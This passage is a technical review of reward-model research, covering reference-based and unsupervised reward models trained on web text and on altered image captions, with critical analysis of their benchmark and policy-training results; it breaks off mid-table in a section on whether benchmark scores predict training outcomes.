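Even with a stronger model available, someone must generate a reference for every training prompt and check that it is good enough. Dou and colleagues expect several references per prompt to make the scores less noisy, especially for open-ended tasks with many good answers, but this would multiply the work.

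Borrowing references from other prompts, which was tried in early trials as a saving, would probably reduce accuracy. In both stages of POLAR's training, the reference and the candidate answered the same prompt. A borrowed reference can show how a good author reasons and writes, but it does not contain the answer, so the reward model has to recognise a correct answer by itself, much as a conventional reward model does.

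Other methods use references that are easier to obtain or less restrictive. *RRC* (2026) describes a common practice with generative reward models, which are language models that read two responses and predict which is better. The reference is the response that the current policy produces by always choosing the most likely next token, and the reward for a new response is the reward model's predicted probability that it is better than the reference. This requires generating only one extra response, and the reference improves along with the policy. POLAR could not use such a reference in the same way, because rewarding a policy for resembling its own typical response would do little to change it. Generative reward models avoid this problem because they reward a response for being better than the reference.

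*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) trains policies to write and still relies on references from a dataset, but it adds the reference to the group of responses that GRPO compares. When the reference scores well, it raises the group's average, so trivial responses fall below that average. A response can score higher than the reference without resembling it, which POLAR's reward makes difficult.

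*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that exact reference answers may be unavailable or insufficient for many tasks, and it uses a reward that depends only on the prompt and the response. A contrastive method for such tasks would have to produce a reward model that scores responses without a reference.

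## Training a reward model on web text without labels

Ordinary web pages can supply training pairs for a reward model that needs no reference. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut passages of web text in two and trained reward models to score the true continuation of each opening above continuations from other passages. POLAR followed its contrastive stage with fine-tuning on human rankings. The main experiments in this paper omit that step, so they test whether learning to match openings with their continuations can replace preference labels entirely.

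Fan and colleagues call their work a pilot study. They trained each reward model on 11 million tokens, while the larger POLAR model's contrastive stage used 3.6 trillion.

### From web pages to comparisons

The training text comes from collections of mathematical web pages, mostly FineMath. Fan and colleagues chose mathematics so that they could easily separate test items that resemble the training text from those that don't, such as questions about safety. They join the pages into one long stream and cut it every 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each chunk serve as the prompt and the other 1,024 as the response, so the prompt often ends mid-sentence.

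One FineMath page contains a problem about finding the height of a room with a 24-by-48-foot floor and a 56-foot space diagonal, followed immediately by the answer, 16 feet. The rest of the page is a request to report spelling mistakes and a list of similar problems about boxes. The true continuation of such a page is mostly more box problems, which is very different from a good answer to a user's question. Nobody labelled these passages for the experiment, but FineMath's creators had sorted their pages by quality and Fan and colleagues used the better ones, so the training data still reflects some judgment of quality.

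Write s(x, y) for the score of continuation y after opening x. A batch contains B openings, x₁ to x_B, and their true continuations, y₁ to y_B. For each opening, the other B − 1 continuations in the batch serve as negatives. The main loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all these comparisons:

L_match = average over i and j ≠ i of −log σ( s(xᵢ, yᵢ) − s(xᵢ, yⱼ) ).

A second loss penalises scores that are far from zero:

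L_centre = average over i of [ s(xᵢ, yᵢ)² + average over j ≠ i of s(xᵢ, yⱼ)² ].

Training minimises L_match + λ · L_centre, with λ = 0.01. For a batch of three, the scores form a matrix with the true pairs on the diagonal. The numbers here are invented.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | **2.0** | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| x₂ | 0.0 | **1.0** | −0.5 |
| x₃ | 0.5 | 1.5 | **1.0** |

Each row gives two comparisons. In the first row, the true continuation scores higher by 1.5 and 3.0, for losses of 0.20 and 0.05. In the second, it scores higher by 1.0 and 1.5, for losses of 0.31 and 0.20. In the third, it scores 0.5 above y₁ but 0.5 below y₂, for losses of 0.47 and 0.97. The six losses average 0.37, and the one comparison in the wrong order accounts for 44% of that. The penalty term is 2.67, which adds 0.027 to the loss after multiplication by λ.

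The penalty settles two things that the matching loss leaves open. It fixes the free constant for each opening, so that the true continuation's score and the average wrong one's score cancel out. It also limits how far apart the scores can get. A true continuation is almost never identical to a continuation of some other passage, so a flexible network could separate the two perfectly and then keep lowering the matching loss by enlarging every gap. With the penalty, the best gap d for a perfectly separated opening minimises

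log(1 + e^(−d)) + λd²/2,

which gives about 3.4 at λ = 0.01.

Fan and colleagues report a gap of around 4 on held-out text. They also ran a Skywork-V2 reward model on some of their pairs, and it favoured the true continuation by a similar margin, so ordinary preference training evidently teaches a reward model something about continuations too. The similarity between the margins means little, though, because the gap depends so much on λ. At λ = 0.001, it is 5.2.

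### The theorem on nuisance features

The wrong continuations in a batch are the true continuations of other openings, so each continuation is as common among them as it is in the text overall. Without the penalty, the ideal score is therefore the pointwise mutual information between the opening and the continuation, which is high when the opening makes the continuation much more likely.

A later paper on images and text credits the work with a theorem about nuisance features, meaning properties such as length or layout that should not affect a score. The March 2026 version of Fan and colleagues' paper has no such theorem. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, cite a NeurIPS 2026 version for it, describe it as giving the weight of a nuisance in the ideal score, and restate it for their own loss. In their form, the theorem is the density-ratio result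 with a scaling factor β from the loss:

s(x, y) = (1/β) · log[ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ] + C,

where q is again the distribution of negatives and C is a constant. (C is the same for all prompts because Li and colleagues also compare responses to different prompts. Fan and colleagues' matching loss allows a different constant for each opening, and has β = 1.)

To see what this implies for a nuisance, split a response into its content z and the nuisance n. The logarithm then splits into two parts:

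log[ p(z|x) / q(z|x) ] + log[ p(n|z, x) / q(n|z, x) ].

The second part is the nuisance's contribution. It is zero if, among responses with the same content, the nuisance is equally common in the positives and the negatives. Equal frequency overall is not enough, as Li and colleagues show with an example. Among the positives, 40% of responses are long with content A, 10% are short with A, 10% are long with content B and 40% are short with B. Among the negatives, the shares are 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, in the same order. Half the responses are long in both groups, yet the ideal score is higher for the long version of A than for the short one by log 16, or about 2.8, and higher for the short version of B by the same amount.

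The effect of training on web text differs between nuisances such as length and layout. Every continuation has exactly 1,024 tokens, so length never separates a true continuation from a wrong one. Li and colleagues point out that holding a nuisance fixed leaves its weight undetermined, so the reward model may keep whatever preference for long or short responses it had at the start. Layout does help identify the true continuation, because an opening full of typeset formulas usually continues with more of them. The reward model therefore learns to favour responses whose layout matches the prompt's.

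Scoring a continuation on its own features, regardless of the opening, does not lower the loss, because every continuation is the true one in its own row and a negative in all the others. Suppose all nine scores in the batch of three are zero, which gives a matching loss of log 2, or 0.69. If the network then adds 1 to every score in the first column because y₁ is better written, the loss falls in the first row but rises in the other two, and the average rises to 0.77. A reward model should recognise good writing, but this training discourages it from doing so unless the opening makes good writing more likely.

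Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about correctness. In their simplified model, the same share of responses is correct for every topic and prompt. Correctness therefore cancels out of the ideal score, which measures only whether the response is on topic.

In mathematics, however, the prompt often determines the correct answer. An opening that ends in "7 × 8 =" might continue with 56 in 95% of cases and with 54 in 1%. If both numbers are equally common overall, the ideal score for 56 is higher than that for 54 by log 95, or about 4.6. In the earlier example, "Canberra" led "Sydney" by only 0.7. A reward model can learn correctness this way if the prompt determines the answer and most web pages give the correct one, so the gains should be largest in mathematics.

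### Gains on RewardBench 2

Fan and colleagues also found this. They tested variants of the method on the base model Llama-3.2-3B and measured the gain in accuracy on RewardBench 2. The standard version uses batches of 32, FineMath text cut mid-sentence, and the score penalty. Every other row changes one of these settings.

| Version | Mathematics | Safety | Other subsets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
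| Standard | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| Batches of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| Batches of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Text from InfiMM-WebMath | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |
| Cuts only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| No score penalty | +16.9 | +5.9 | +8.6 | +6.4 |

These gains are over the same backbone with an untrained scoring head, which has random weights. Five such heads averaged about 26% (95% confidence interval 22.3% to 29.7%) on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25% on most items. The trained model's reported score is 36.2%. A gain of 7.7 points therefore takes the reward model from roughly chance to somewhat above it, whereas the gains from WorldPM's forum votes or POLAR's pre-training were over reward models that already worked.

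The gains are also peaks, each taken from the best point on a learning curve, and the columns do not seem to share the same point. RewardBench 2 has six subsets, four of which make up "other subsets". If that column is a plain average of the four, the standard version's overall gain should be 8.5 points, but the reported gain is 7.7. The corresponding figures are 3.4 and 0.8 for cuts between sentences, and 9.5 and 6.4 without the penalty. On this reading, the subset gains in every row imply a higher average than the model reached at any one point. Choosing the best point by test score also favours versions with erratic curves, so differences of a point or two between rows mean little.

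### Why harder negatives help

Batch size has a larger effect. Larger batches yield more comparisons from the same text. The team's Hugging Face page lists about 7,000 chunks for each of the two text collections, but no trained reward models. In a batch of B chunks, each chunk is the true continuation in B − 1 comparisons, so one pass through the text gives about 50,000 comparisons with batches of 8 and 222,000 with batches of 32. The larger batches give better results with far fewer updates to the network, roughly 220 compared with 900.

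A larger batch is also more likely to include hard negatives, which are wrong continuations that resemble the true one. These matter because the network learns little from comparisons it already gets right by a wide margin. A comparison in which the true continuation leads by half a point produces about as large a gradient on the scores as 56 comparisons in which it leads by 5 points. Hard negatives also train the network to use more than topic. It can reject a recipe as the continuation of a proof by topic alone, but to reject a passage from another proof it has to recognize what the first proof was about to show. Fan and colleagues make this argument for using text from a single field, where passages share vocabulary and format.

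They suggest that cutting inside sentences helps for the same reason, by making the negatives harder to tell from the true continuation. This is less convincing, because if an opening breaks off after "the sum of the two", most wrong continuations don't complete the sentence grammatically. When every continuation starts with a new sentence, that clue disappears and the task should become harder.

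Cuts inside sentences may help for nearly the opposite reason, by making the network focus on the point where prompt and response meet, while with whole sentences it can succeed by comparing topics. The two versions also differ in other ways, since the sentence-based one packs whole sentences into blocks of varying length, discards short blocks and adds an end marker. Comparing how often each reward model picks the true continuation would at least show which version's task is harder.

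### Other backbones and supervised rivals

Fan and colleagues trained reward models from two Llama base models and two instruction-tuned Qwen models. The table compares each reward model's percentage accuracy on RewardBench 2 with that of the best supervised reward model in the same size group.

| Backbone | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best supervised model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 60.0 | 33.2 | 64.4 |
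| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.6 | 36.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 70.0 | 46.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.8 | 57.0 | 68.8 |

All four supervised scores belong to Skywork models. The smallest Skywork-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 61.3%, higher than all four web-trained models. Fan and colleagues stress that their reward models rank in the top ten of their size groups on RewardBench 2, but those groups have between 4 and 12 members. The last group also includes only models with exactly 7 billion parameters, so it leaves out the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model, which scores 84.1%.

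The largest web-trained model beats some supervised ones, scoring 57.0% compared with 53.3% for InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model. On the original RewardBench, however, the InternLM2 model leads by 87.6% to 73.8%.

Much of the difference between 33.2% and 57.0% probably comes from the backbones rather than the web text. Fan and colleagues note that the instruction-tuned backbones score higher even with untrained heads. They report a largest average gain of 7.7 points for any model, so the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model must have started at 49.3% or above. The method transfers in the sense that accuracy rose in both families, but two families are a small sample, and the absolute scores are a poor measure of how much each backbone learned.

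The gains in safety are the most surprising, since web pages about mathematics contain hardly any refusals of harmful requests. They appear in every row of the ablation table, between 1.7 and 8.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them. The model may simply have learned to score relevant responses higher. A head with random weights would probably not do this, and even a weak preference for relevance could help on any subset. Shen and colleagues' experiment with swapped responses suggests that the benefit might be small on top of ordinary preference training, since learning to match responses to prompts added only one point of accuracy there.

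Fan and colleagues' estimates suggest that machine-made labels are cheap, which makes the low scores matter more. They calculated that using GPT-4o to write and judge every response in ten public preference datasets would cost about $3,700 for writing and $2,000 for judging. The datasets contain some 849,000 pairs, so this comes to two thirds of a cent per pair. Careful human verification, which helped most in the Skywork experiments, costs far more. A developer who only wants to avoid that cost can still get a large machine-labelled dataset for less than $6,000.

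### Training policies in mathematics

A reward model with accuracy near the bottom of a leaderboard can still be useful for training. Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train two Llama policies on the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, with the 7-billion-parameter web-trained model as the reward model. For comparison, they trained the same policies with two Skywork-V2 models and with the same Qwen backbone with an untrained head. The table gives the policies' accuracy on the test problems in per cent.

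| Reward model | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Qwen, untrained head | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen, web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama, 3B) | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The smaller policy's MATH score rose by 15.2 points with the web-trained reward model and by 13.1 points with the untrained one, so most of the improvement did not come from training on web text. The untrained head may already favour correct solutions, which would fit the Qwen backbone's high starting accuracy. Training with almost any reward may also lead the policy to finish its solution within the 512-token limit and state the answer in the expected form.

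The contrastive training itself added 2.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7 points. Gains in all four cases are encouraging, but each figure is the best test result from five epochs of training, and Fan and colleagues report no repeated runs. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so 0.7 points is about nine problems.

The web-trained reward model averages 64.2% over the four columns, compared with 64.5% and 65.2% for the two Skywork models. It therefore comes close to supervised reward models in mathematics, though it trails both on MATH with the larger policy. But the untrained head averages 63.0%, so only about two points separate all four reward models on this test. The test also cannot separate the effect of the training data from that of the backbone. The natural comparison would be a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reward model trained on Skywork's preference pairs, and it might do considerably better than the web-trained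 one.

### Best-of-N and the claim outside mathematics

Fan and colleagues also used two of the web-trained reward models for best-of-N selection, with N from 1 to 32 and three Llama policies of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their summary number is the highest accuracy at any N. Because this includes N = 1, it cannot fall below the accuracy of a single response, even if the reward model lowers accuracy at every larger N.

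The Qwen reward model's curves rose clearly and often steadily. The 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model gave little or no gain with the smallest policy and larger gains with larger policies. The Skywork models did better in most settings, but their lead shrank as the policies improved. It would have shrunk somewhat in any case, because a policy that already solves most problems leaves less room for any reward model to improve its results.

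On GSM8K, the score penalty raised the gain in peak accuracy from 2.8 to 5.4 points. Without it, accuracy also fell as N grew, until the reward model's selections were worse than random ones. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so the penalty must have changed that order and not just their scale. The penalty grows with the square of each score, so it affects extreme scores most. A larger N gives the policy more chances to write a response that the reward model badly overrates, and best-of-N then selects that response. This was hard to predict from the RewardBench 2 results, where the version without the penalty had slightly higher peaks on all the separate subsets.

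*Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* claims in its abstract that its reward models match or exceed strong supervised ones of similar size in best-of-N selection and policy training. Outside mathematics, the evidence is two best-of-N tests. ToxiGen asks whether a statement is hateful, and IFEval checks whether a response follows explicit instructions. On ToxiGen, the Qwen reward model sometimes beat at least one of the two Skywork models. Fan and colleagues mention no such success on IFEval. But ToxiGen allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer, so the reward model only has to score the right label above the wrong one, which is very different from judging whether a chatbot's response is safe.

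The claim therefore does not generally hold outside mathematics. The project page for *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* describes the Skywork models as usually stronger in absolute terms, and their RewardBench 2 scores are at least 11 points higher at every size. The reported GRPO runs all used mathematics problems, so they do not show whether a reward model trained on web text can improve a policy's answers to ordinary requests.

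## Training a reward model for images and text on altered captions

A reward model trained on web text learns about correctness only where a text's opening determines the right answer. Li and colleagues tried to fix this by training vision-language models, which take images and text as input, with negative examples that stay on topic but get a fact wrong. The reward model learns to score a description of an image above the same description with a detail changed.

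### A small scorer on a frozen network

The backbone is a Qwen3-VL model with between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and its weights stay frozen throughout. Training adjusts only a linear scorer, or probe, which reads the hidden states at one layer partway up the network. For an image x, a prompt q and a response y, the score is

s(x, q, y) = w · (average of hₜ over the tokens t of y),

where hₜ is the hidden state of token t at the chosen layer and w holds one weight for each dimension of that state. With the smallest backbone, w has 2,048 numbers. Training takes about a thousandth of the compute of fine-tuning the whole backbone, not counting the pass through the backbone that both methods need.

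The positives come from 70,000 captions in PixMo-Cap. To make that dataset, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (*Molmo and PixMo*, 2024) asked annotators to describe web images aloud for 60 to 90 seconds, then used a language model to turn the transcripts into captions. Producing the positives therefore took a lot of human work, even though nobody had to compare two captions.

A simple program makes the negatives by editing the captions. For example, "two brown horses beside a red fence" becomes "two brown horses beside a blue fence". The table shows the mix in a set of 15,000 pairs.

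| Alteration | Share of pairs | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Change a colour, number, size or spatial word | 50% | 1.00 |
| Change every colour, number and spatial word | 15% | 1.00 |
| Replace the end with the end of another caption | 17% | 0.82 |
| Reorder the sentences and drop about 30% of them | 10% | 0.69 |
| Use the caption of another image | 8% | 1.10 |

Training uses batches of eight pairs. Write sᵢ⁺ for the score of the i-th true caption and sⱼ⁻ for the score of the j-th altered one, each scored with its own image. The loss is

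average over all i and j of −log σ( β(sᵢ⁺ − sⱼ⁻) ), with β = 0.1.

Only 8 of the 64 comparisons in a batch involve two captions for the same image. The other 56 train the model to score the true caption of one image above the altered caption of another, which makes scores comparable between images.

### Why captions of other images make poor negatives

In one experiment, every negative was the true caption of another image. The reward model, with an unfrozen 2-billion-parameter backbone, reached 99% accuracy on this contrastive task. It then scored 55.9% on *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a set of 5,211 labelled pairs for testing judges of vision-language models. The untrained backbone scored 56.3%, so near-perfect accuracy on the contrastive task did not improve the benchmark score. Training on altered versions of the same image's caption gave a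 score of 58.2%.

A scorer mostly learns about topic from captions of other images, as it does from continuations from other web pages. Li and colleagues show in a simplified model that it can also learn about correctness from edited captions. Suppose a share η of the original captions is correct, and each edit makes a correct caption incorrect or an incorrect one correct. The ideal score is then higher for the correct version by log(η/(1 − η)), which is 2.2 if 90% of the originals are correct. The original captions can therefore contain mistakes, as long as they are correct more often than the edited ones.

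Editing also keeps the author and style the same in both captions. When Li and colleagues instead used human captions as positives and a model's captions of the same images as negatives, the scorer got only 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. It had learned to prefer human writing, which doesn't help when models wrote both responses. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* by having a model introduce errors into its own answers. They used these pairs, and others built from majority votes, to train an 11-billion-parameter model that writes out its judgments. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 38.3% to 53.8%, but its accuracy on safety questions hardly changed.

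A scorer might detect some edits without looking at the image, because reordered sentences read oddly and some false details, such as a purple motorcycle, are unlikely. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found that models that couldn't see the images could beat vision-language models on several tests that used such captions. The tables in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* include no scorer without the image, which would have been a useful control. They do include evidence that the scorers detect more than editing. The scorers ranked a caption above a copy with one false detail at least 93% of the time, but when an edit kept the caption true, the 2-billion-parameter scorer preferred the original only 51% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter scorer preferred it 29% of the time, which is harder to explain.

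### Accuracy on three benchmarks

The best result is on VL-RewardBench, where the 32-billion-parameter scorer reached 72.4%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) built this benchmark from 1,250 pairs, 60% of which test for hallucination, meaning claims about things that are not in the image. They recommend averaging accuracy across the three categories so that hallucination does not dominate. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The untrained models score a response by the probability they assign to it. The last row, from *Learning What Matters* (2026), shows a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

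| Model | Hallucination | Reasoning | General | All pairs | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.6 | 70.5 | 49.1 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, altered captions | 81.0 | 66.3 | 47.5 | 72.4 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, untrained | 59.8 | 52.7 | 52.5 | 56.9 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, altered captions | 76.2 | 58.7 | 42.5 | 66.9 | 59.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, untrained | 61.6 | 54.6 | 42.5 | 57.0 | 52.9 |
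| GLM-4.1V-9B, altered captions | 67.8 | 56.8 | 34.8 | 60.2 | 53.1 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward 7B | 79.8 | 60.9 | 65.8 | 73.0 | 68.8 |

The 32-billion-parameter scorer beats GPT-4o only on hallucination. This is also the category closest to its training task, since one of the datasets behind it made its rejected responses by adding errors to accurate image descriptions. On general requests, training on altered captions lowered accuracy in both pairs of rows, and it did the same for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models. The category has only about 180 pairs, so each drop is uncertain, but all four go the same way. (Accuracy below 50% is possible here because the benchmark's creators kept pairs that several small models had misjudged.)

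The method transfers only partly to GLM-4.1V-9B, which is from a second model family. On VL-RewardBench, the average of the three categories rose by 0.2 points. On Multimodal RewardBench, overall accuracy rose from 56.5% to 69.2%, but accuracy on knowledge, mathematics and questions about images fell.

Smaller reward models also do at least as well as the 32-billion-parameter scorer. Skywork-VL-Reward, with 7 billion parameters, scores slightly higher across all pairs and almost 4 points higher on the average of the three categories. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) reports 70.0% on that average for another 7-billion-parameter model.

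GPT-4o is now a fairly weak baseline. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) tested judges on newer models' output, including generated and edited images, and concluded that GPT-4o was no longer suitable for evaluating the best multimodal models. It averaged 59.7% on their benchmark, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.3%. The 32-billion-parameter scorer got 59.9%, while the same Qwen backbone got 64.6% when asked to write out a judgment with no extra training. The scorer takes less compute, because it needs only one pass through the network per response and writes nothing. But Li and colleagues compared the two methods on only one benchmark, so the scorer's lead over the untrained models on other benchmarks may partly reflect a poor way of using those models.

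They also compared altered captions with labelled preferences. With the backbone frozen, they trained the 2-billion-parameter scorer on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a public dataset in which AI models judged how faithful responses were to the image. It reached 54.4% on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 58.4% after training on the same number of altered-caption pairs. The altered captions were longer, so training on them used more than twice as many tokens. Training the whole backbone on the RLAIF-V pairs gave 61.3%, higher than either, so the advantage of altered captions in this comparison applies to a frozen backbone.

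### Labelled data chose the layer

The layer the scorer takes its input from affects accuracy more than any training setting Li and colleagues tried. The best layer was 4 below the last in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, 6 below in the 4-billion-parameter one, and 12 below in the two largest Qwen models and in GLM. For the 4-billion-parameter model, moving from the last layer to the best one raised accuracy on the same five categories from 57.5% to 63.3%.

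Those categories come from Multimodal RewardBench, which the team had also used to choose the layer. The method therefore depends on labelled preferences, though only for this choice, and the 5.8 points may slightly overstate the gain. On VL-RewardBench, which the team did not use for this choice, the better layer added 2.1 points overall and 7.4 on hallucination. Several neighbouring layers work about equally well, so a developer with a new backbone might need only a few labels to find a good one.

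By comparison, changing the optimiser, the length of training, the form of the loss or the difficulty of the training task hardly mattered. A scorer trained with one word changed per caption ranked 82% of held-out pairs correctly, and one trained with every editable word changed (13.6 on average) ranked 99.6% correctly, but the two scorers' results on the two benchmarks differed by less than a point.

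### The length shortcut

The five categories leave out safety because the results on it turned out to reflect the models' preferences about response length. The 2-billion-parameter scorer got 99.8% on safety and the 8-billion-parameter one got 18.7%, although both were trained on the same altered captions. The smaller model's scores fell as responses got longer (correlation −0.57), while the larger model's rose (+0.44).

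This preference remained even when most altered captions were the same length as the originals. It can come from the backbone or from comparisons between different images, and it can change which scorer ranks higher. The smaller scorer leads 70.8% to 65.9% on all of Multimodal RewardBench, but the larger one leads 65.8% to 60.2% on the five categories.

### Equal accuracy with different negatives

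The next experiment tests whether two scorers with the same benchmark accuracy have learned the same thing. Li and colleagues sorted the altered captions with CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text matches an image. One group contained the quarter of pairs where the alteration lowered the CLIP score the most, and the other a quarter where the score barely changed, though the paper's abstract calls these groups halves. They then trained a separate 2-billion-parameter scorer on 15,000 pairs from each group.

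| Test (accuracy in per cent) | Edits CLIP misses | Edits CLIP detects |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4 | 56.8 |

The two scorers are practically tied on Multimodal RewardBench, but one is 6.4 points better at judging hallucination and the other is 6.6 points better at judging reasoning. The hallucination gap is about 48 of 749 pairs, which is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test pairs. The reasoning gap is less certain, at about 21 of 317 pairs. Each scorer comes from a single training run. With 4-billion-parameter scorers and fewer training pairs, the hallucination gap was 4.4 points, but the scorers were further apart overall, by 1.6 points across the five categories.

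Li and colleagues explain this with a formula for w. Write d for the hidden-state average of a true caption minus that of an altered one. If training minimises the loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², the best weights satisfy

w = (β/λ) · average of σ(−β w·d) · d.

The weights w are therefore an average of the differences between true and altered captions, in which pairs the scorer still gets wrong count for more. If the hidden states had just two dimensions, one tracking whether colours are right and the other whether counts are right, a scorer trained on data where nine in ten edits change a colour would put more weight on colours. One trained on data where nine in ten edits change a number would put more weight on counts. Both scorers would rank a response with the right colour above one with the wrong colour when the counts are equal, but they could disagree when one response has better colours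 and the other has better counts. Their accuracy would be about the same on a benchmark with few such conflicts, or one where the response with better colours is preferred as often as the one with better counts.

This explains how the choice of pairs can determine the reward, but the formula doesn't predict which scorer will be better at what. It also describes a simpler optimiser than the one the team used, as they acknowledge. The experiment varied where the edits fell in the captions as well as how visible they were. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens, while the captions average 150 words, so in 43% of all pairs the edit came after the text CLIP processes. The group that CLIP missed comes from those pairs. The scorer trained on that group may differ because it learned from edits near the end of captions, not because the edits were subtle.

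These results show that average accuracy on one mix of questions can hide large differences between reward models, and that choosing different negatives is enough to produce those differences. Accuracy is still useful, since the difference did appear on a second preference benchmark.

### Training on the policy's own errors

If the pairs determine the reward, the most useful ones should resemble the choices the reward model will have to make. For best-of-N, these are choices between responses from the same policy. Li and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from Qwen3-VL policies with 2 and 8 billion parameters and checked them automatically. They compared answers to questions with a key and checked captions with CHAIR, which tests whether the objects a caption names are in the image. They then paired correct with incorrect responses to the same prompt and trained a 2-billion-parameter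 scorer on 3,462 such pairs.

The table shows how often the selected caption named an absent object, averaged over two sets of prompts and both policies.

| Caption selected | Captions naming an absent object (%) |
|---|---|
| Policy's single response, taking the likeliest token each time | 37.1 |
| Random choice from 16 | 39.1 |
| 8B scorer trained on altered captions | 39.7 |
| 2B scorer trained on the policy's own errors | 32.1 |
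| Best possible choice from 16 | 7.7 |

The scorer trained on altered captions could spot an error planted in a caption, but it did no better than chance at picking the most accurate of 16 independently written captions. The scorer trained on the policy's own errors cut hallucination by 5.1 points compared with the policy's single response, only about a fifth of the way from a random choice to the best possible one.

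This better selector scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 67.9% for the 2-billion-parameter scorer trained on altered captions. It scored lower even on the hallucination pairs, at 68.8% compared with 76.9%. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences between the benchmark pairs and the new training pairs. The benchmark's hallucination pairs contain other models' responses and errors much like those planted in the altered captions, while 70% of the new training pairs were answers to questions.

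The paper's abstract describes the new scorer as less accurate on every reward benchmark, but its tables contradict this. The new scorer did slightly better on the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 (53.9% compared with 53.3%). A 4-billion-parameter version that started from the altered-caption scorer also improved on VL-RewardBench, from 68.0% to 69.0%. The tables give no captioning results for that version, so it is unclear whether one scorer can do well on both captioning and reward benchmarks.

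CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the final measure, so the 5.1-point gain shows that the selected captions named fewer absent objects, but not that they were more accurate in other ways or just as informative. The training pairs also seem to come from the same pools of responses used in the test. In a cleaner check, the team left out all pairs from one of the two sets of caption prompts and tested on that set. Hallucination fell by 4.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 6.9. The training data still included captions from the other set, although the paper calls this a task the scorer never trained on.

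Results for generated images were similar but less certain. On 160 difficult prompts, a scorer trained on verified successes and failures picked an image that passed an automatic check 5.4 percentage points more often than random selection did (confidence interval 0.5 to 10.3). Selecting with CLIP, which required no new training, gained 3.0 points over random selection. As with the captions, the same program labelled the training images and graded the selected ones.

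### A training-free judge and one round of policy training

Training on altered captions produced useful selectors in one setting, a set of 500 hard questions about images. The 8-billion-parameter policy often repeated the same wrong answer, so taking the most common of its 16 answers was right only 66.8% of the time. The 2-billion-parameter scorer picked a right answer 77.6% of the time. However, choosing the answer to which the untrained 2-billion-parameter backbone assigned the highest probability reached 76.0%, a difference within the margin of error. On two standard sets of questions, where the policy's most common answer was more reliable, that answer beat the scorer's choice by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

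Li and colleagues also tried one round of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses. They built three sets of pairs from the 2-billion-parameter policy's responses, choosing one set with an altered-caption scorer, one with the automatic checks and one at random. The share of captions naming an absent object fell from 44.6% to 39.0% with the scorer's pairs, 41.4% with the automatic checks' pairs and 41.2% with the random pairs.

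Random pairs therefore achieved more than half of the largest reduction. The scorer's pairs also made captions 7% shorter, which leaves fewer chances for mistakes. The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image fell from 8.3% to 7.9% with the scorer's pairs, 7.3% with the checked pairs and 8.2% with random pairs, so the checked pairs did best on this measure. The team therefore claims no benefit from the selector in policy training. They did not run reinforcement learning against any of the scorers.

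## Whether benchmark scores predict the results of training

In the POLAR ablation, two reward models with almost the same accuracy trained policies that ended 2.4 points apart. That comparison used only one pair of reward models and one policy model. Other studies have tested the link between benchmark scores and training results more broadly, by training or selecting with many reward models and comparing the outcomes with the scores. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) checked the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations against the votes of real users. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) ran a simulation in which one reward model stands in for the human. The papers on RewardBench 2, RMB and the probing method of Huo and colleagues also report checks of this link.

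The table gives Pearson correlations between benchmark score and outcome, except for RMB, which reports rank correlations in a chart.

| Study | Reward models | Policy | Method | Outcome measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | 12,190 user votes | 0.77 |
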